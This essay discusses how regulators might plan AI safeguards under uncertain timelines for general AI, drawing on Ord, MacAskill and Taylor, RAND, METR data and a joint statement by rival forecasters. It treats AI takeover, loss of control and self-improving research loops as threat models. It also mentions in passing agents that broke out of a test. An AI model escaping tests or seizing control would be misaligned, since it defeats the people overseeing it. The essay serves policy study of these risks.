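So far the model treats safeguards as if they worked as soon as the regulator paid for them. Many take years. If a safeguard takes L years to build and the regulator waits W years before starting, it will be too late with probability

F(W + L),

where F(t) is the chance that general AI arrives within t years.

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives his probability distribution for when "transformative AI" will arrive. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but he gives it about a 10% chance of arriving within three years and 20% within five. A regulator that looked only at the median might decide to start a five-year project in 2033. By Ord's figures, the project would then have a 50% chance of finishing too late, compared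 with 20% if it started now.

Another forecaster might agree that the median date for general AI is 2038 but give it only a 2% chance of arriving in the next five years. That forecaster could safely wait a while before starting on a safeguard that is slow to build, because the chance of early arrival matters more than the median for such safeguards. If a safeguard takes only six months to build, the regulator could wait until the danger looked much closer.

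Slow projects also lose value because general AI may arrive before they take effect. Another comment on Brundage's essay points out that a technology needing 30 years to take effect loses more than half its value for someone whose median for general AI is 20 years away. Ord thinks people overdo this reasoning. He nearly did not write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared general AI was too close. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, so on his distribution of arrival dates, a new one has roughly a four in five chance of doing so before general AI arrives. The same argument applies to founding a research field or training students.

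Some preparations also go out of date. Ord notes that nine years ago there were no large language models, and that by 2035 the leading companies, the main technologies and the governments in charge may all be different. A regulator could therefore start early on work that will last, such as hiring testers and obtaining a legal right of access to models, and design particular tests later. If the regulator is unsure whether the law granting access will take one year or four to pass, it should plan for four.

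Knowing the date more precisely helps most when the date is near. A researcher who commented on Brundage's essay would scale up the best existing safety methods if general AI were five years away, look for new concepts if it were ten, and build up the field and mentor people if it were twenty. The researcher thought the difference between 20 and 25 years mattered much less.

### Whether early dates deserve extra weight

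Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge against general AI arriving early, giving that possibility more weight than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. If general AI arrives in 2028, most of the people who will ever work on making it safe are already doing so, and one more could make a noticeable difference. If it arrives in 2045, thousands of others will have joined by then. An early arrival may also be more dangerous, because people will know less about how to control the system.

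William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026), which they call a rough research note. They define leverage as the expected impact of a given strategy if general AI arrives at a particular time, regardless of how likely that time is. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

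Some people think later dates give efforts to reduce AI risks a better chance of success. There would be more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. AI progress would probably also be slower after AI research is automated, which would give institutions time to react. For a while, safety organisations might even be able to use AI systems that do research about as well as people and are still under control.

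MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But growth also supports Ord's argument, because if returns diminish as in the budget model, an extra researcher in a field six times as large adds only a sixth as much.

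Their less familiar argument is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. They estimate that a future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI automated research in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They also estimate that it would be 55% to 90% more valuable if this happened in 2035 than in 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by 2045. These percentages are political guesses, and someone with a different view of American or Chinese power would get different ones.

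If these estimates are roughly right, someone should focus on general AI arriving in 2027 only if they could reduce the chance of a takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as if it arrived in 2035. Forethought finds this plausible for researchers and policymakers who can start immediately. It is less plausible for donors, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars at short notice. For work on other problems, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, MacAskill and Taylor think people can probably make the most difference if general AI is more than ten years away.

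A group can multiply the probability that general AI arrives in each period by the group's leverage in that period, then divide its effort in proportion to the results. Suppose it gives general AI a 25% chance of arriving early, 35% in the middle and 40% late. If its leverage halves from each period to the next, the early period should get 48% of its effort. If its leverage doubles instead, the early period should get only 10%. Few people who publish a timeline also publish an estimate of their leverage, although it affects the result just as much.

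Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney recommends that people specialise even when they agree on the probabilities. People at frontier developers or in key government jobs would focus on very short timelines, and people still at school would focus on longer ones. By that reasoning, the regulator's new team should lean towards early dates, and the ministry that funds doctoral training should lean towards late ones.

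### RAND's framework

Sarma and colleagues at RAND worked out how governments could plan without settling on a date for general AI. They trace disagreements about dates to three questions whose answers would change a forecaster's timeline.

- **Capability.** Will more computing power and data be enough to turn current methods into general AI? Sarma and colleagues think training runs costing $10 billion or more will be the most informative test. The thing to watch is whether the resulting models cope with unfamiliar problems, since both sides expect ordinary benchmark scores to keep rising.
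- **Diffusion.** How quickly would general AI change the economy? This may be hard to settle in advance. Fast adoption with little effect on productivity is what one would expect if AI spreads slowly, but it is also what one would expect in the early years of a technology that later transforms everything.
- **Takeoff.** Once AI matches people at the most important cognitive tasks, how fast will it improve, and will anyone outside see it in time? The share of AI research that AI has automated would be the best evidence. Even a rapid rise in that share would not settle the matter, because companies might need more automation just to keep up their existing pace.

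One sceptical view of capability is that current systems can neither reach general AI nor invent the methods that would. This contradicts the view of people who accept that language models lack something but expect faster research to find it.

Different expectations about AI progress lead to different policies. Someone who thinks current methods are enough to reach general AI, and that AI will speed up research, expects it by the early 2030s and wants urgent spending on safety. Someone who thinks deep learning will hit fundamental limits expects general AI in the 2050s or later, and would concentrate on governing narrow AI systems and avoid preparing too much. Someone else may expect fast technical progress but slow economic change, and would adjust labour policy in response to events.

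A common argument for planning around early dates is that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy systems with dangerous abilities without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid for testing facilities and trained staff early, but these are useful anyway.

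Sarma and colleagues give equal space to the opposing argument. Money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and can weaken the defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The argument from asymmetry can also justify almost any amount of spending, since every extra safety measure might help prevent some catastrophe.

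One approach is to sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination are worthwhile whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies depend on the date, such as imposing strict safety requirements soon, which makes sense only if it is early, or waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense only if it is late. Governments should state their assumptions about the date openly and plan to review them.

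Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They would let labour policy wait for actual job losses, but only if governments have already built the programmes they would need. Unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislation and administration to expand, so a government that waited for mass redundancies before starting to expand them would be too late to help the first people affected.

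The weakest part of this framework is its recommendation to keep supporting domestic AI research whatever the timeline. RAND wants to preserve American leadership in AI, but someone who expects a dangerous general AI in 2027 would say that the case for subsidising faster progress depends on the date more than the case for almost any other policy. Sorting policies by timeline also does not settle how much to spend on each. Thirty people cannot build every capacity that might be useful, so the regulator still needs some view of the stakes.

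### Whether RAND's triggers have been met

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should make planners reconsider. For example, they say planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. By early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that either had happened, though one or both might have.

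The best public measurement for the first trigger is Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days, which is about as long as METR's tasks can measure. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, horizons would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in October 2026 if they doubled every 89 days, or in about July 2027 if they doubled every 196 days. These horizons are for a 50% success rate, and few managers would say that a system that fails half the time can complete the project.

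For the second trigger, we can extend Anthropic's estimates of the share of its research that Claude led, which were under 1% in February and 26% in August. A straight line reaches 50% in about February 2027, and an S-shaped curve reaches it around October 2026. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting people, which suggests that the share was still well below half that autumn. "Led" may also not mean the same thing as "substantially automated", and the estimates cover only one company.

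Nobody outside the companies can tell for certain whether AI has passed the 50% mark. Sarma and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and suggest that laboratories share their data on automated research with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. Meanwhile, a regulator has little reason to wait for proof, because a reassessment takes a few weeks of staff time and both quantities are close enough to the threshold to justify one now.

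Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and policy barely changed. People disagree about what a milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can specify beforehand. Since officials may ignore a trigger that doesn't automatically set off a response, a regulator could commit to publishing a decision within, say, 30 days of a milestone without committing to what that decision would be.

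Sarma and colleagues' own list of indicators shows how often such reviews may be necessary. Early in 2026, they described leading models as well below expert level on FrontierMath and limited in their ability to carry out complex operations by themselves. By September, both descriptions were out of date. They had expected something like this, and say annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s.

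### Sorting risks by urgency and consequence

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference proposed another way to set priorities, which rates each situation on its urgency and its potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it could spread and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The scheme sets no numerical thresholds for either scale.

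| Urgency | Potential consequences | Response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Contain the harm quickly: share reports between platforms, act against misuse, warn people and offer remedies |
| Lower, with a long time to intervene | Wide and gradual | Monitor the effects for years and adjust training, job support or teaching |
| High | Wide and hard to reverse | Test for dangerous abilities before deployment, then strengthen safeguards, restrict use or postpone deployment; keep the means to take over or roll back |
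| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Rely on quality checks, human review and user feedback, with periodic reviews |

A wave of voice-cloning fraud belongs in the first row. The second row suits harms that build up over time. In one experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, those who had an AI tutor that could give them answers did better during practice, but once they lost access to it, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI. Bank of Korea research found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The research could not isolate AI's contribution, which is a good reason to keep monitoring.

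The scheme improves on a ranking of broad categories because two cases of the same kind of risk can call for different responses. One wrongful rejection by a hiring program is local and fairly easy to correct. If thousands of employers used the program, the harm would be much wider. The World Internet Conference says that a substantial expansion in use should prompt a new assessment. The fourth row relies on user feedback, which would fail here because rejected applicants seldom know that a program assessed them.

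The scheme gives no date for general AI, but how it treats a risk can depend on the date one expects. Someone who expects general AI in 2060 would place loss of control over it among the risks to monitor, because people would have decades to intervene, while someone who expects it in 2028 would place the same risk among those that require tests and possibly postponement now. The World Internet Conference leans towards caution, and says that research which could lead to superintelligence requires particular care until developers have established that it would be safe and controllable. The scheme does not allocate money between its rows, so a regulator would still need something like the budget model.

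### What people with different timelines agree on

Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI when he wrote his essay, argued that most of the necessary actions are the same across any reasonable range of dates for general AI. His examples include assessing the risks of deployed systems more rigorously, bringing competent people into government, and starting serious regulation. He accepted that the necessary actions would differ if general AI were one year away rather than a hundred.

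*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, gives this some support. It is a joint statement by the forecasters behind the first work and the Princeton researchers behind the second. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find few. Both groups expected AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, which they defined roughly as systems at least as good as top people at virtually everything, and faster and cheaper. They also agreed that things would not be normal at all if such systems arrived within a decade.

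The two groups' agreement on policy is more useful to a regulator. Both say alignment is unsolved and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current AI autonomously make important decisions or control critical systems, such as data centres and nuclear weapons. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also want governments to build up their own expertise and to watch for rapid AI improvement in secret, which both groups say would be dangerous.

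One of the statement's forecasts soon became out of date. In 2025 all five researchers thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but a year later the AI Futures Project's forecasters saw a substantial chance of something very similar before 2028. None of the agreed measures depended on the earlier forecast, which is good evidence that they are robust.

The table compares some concrete measures across the four positions. Several entries, particularly in the first position's column, are inferences from a position's argument rather than policies its supporters have published.

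| Measure | Fix data and deployment | Build resilience to misuse | Prepare for general AI soon | Act on capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of hiring, welfare and medical software | First priority | Support | Lower priority | Outside its scope |
| Compulsory incident reports | Support | Support | Support | Support |
| Outside evaluators at frontier developers | Support, especially if they examine data | Support | Support, with access like employees' | Support, because thresholds need trustworthy tests |
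| Help for hospitals and local services to install security fixes | Compatible | First priority | Useful but not enough | First priority |
| Protection of model weights against theft | Little effect on its main concerns | Useful, but no substitute for wider defences | High priority | Support, because theft removes the time to prepare |
| Open release of the most capable models' weights | Could help outside auditors | Support, with caution | Oppose | Delay until defenders are ready |
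| Restricted access to dangerous abilities | Little effect on its main concerns | Mostly oppose | Support, but not enough | Support for a limited time |
| Slowdown or pause in frontier development | Would not repair existing systems | Oppose on present evidence | Support | Only if safeguards fall behind abilities |

The regulator could begin with incident reports and outside evaluators, which have support from all four positions. Even these have to compete for staff, because someone who spends all day on reports of wrongful welfare decisions has no time for reports of agents that broke out of a test.

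### Where the conflicts are real

The joint statement does not mention pauses, open weights or restricted access, and on these a government cannot satisfy everyone by adding another programme.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to open model weights, while people with short timelines object that nobody can recall a model once it is released. Supporters of thresholds would judge each ability separately, so a developer might release a model that is good at translation but withhold one that can take over hospital networks. Evidence about whether open models help attackers or defenders more could narrow this disagreement, but collecting some of it would require releasing models first.

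The dispute over restricted access is partly about who gets an ability first. When OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, it gave some defenders a head start, but probably not small hospitals. Setting a time limit on the restrictions and giving more defenders early access would answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that restrictions handicap defenders. These changes would not satisfy people who fear loss of control, because a developer that restricts its customers can still use the same model freely in its own research.

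Pauses are harder to compromise on. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is one of paradigm. AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will overcome the obstacles that predictions of slow change rely on. If that is right, a government that waits for proof may get it too late to act. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a pause would delay useful products and give governments more power over research to prevent something that would not have happened anyway.

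Planning for the midpoint between forecasts does not help. If one adviser expects general AI in 2028 and another in 2060, a plan built around 2044 would be far too late if the first is right and needlessly early if the second is. Narayanan and Kapoor have written about why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, and how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

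Narrower rules about automated research leave more room for agreement, and Narayanan has come to prefer them to limits on computing power. Under one such rule, proposed by Amodei, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Hospitals, schools and ordinary software companies could still use existing models. The wait would burden mostly a few companies if the feared loop turned out to be impossible. If the loop turned out to be real, outside evaluators would have time to study each new model before the company used it in research, though two or three months may still be too short to establish whether the model is safe.
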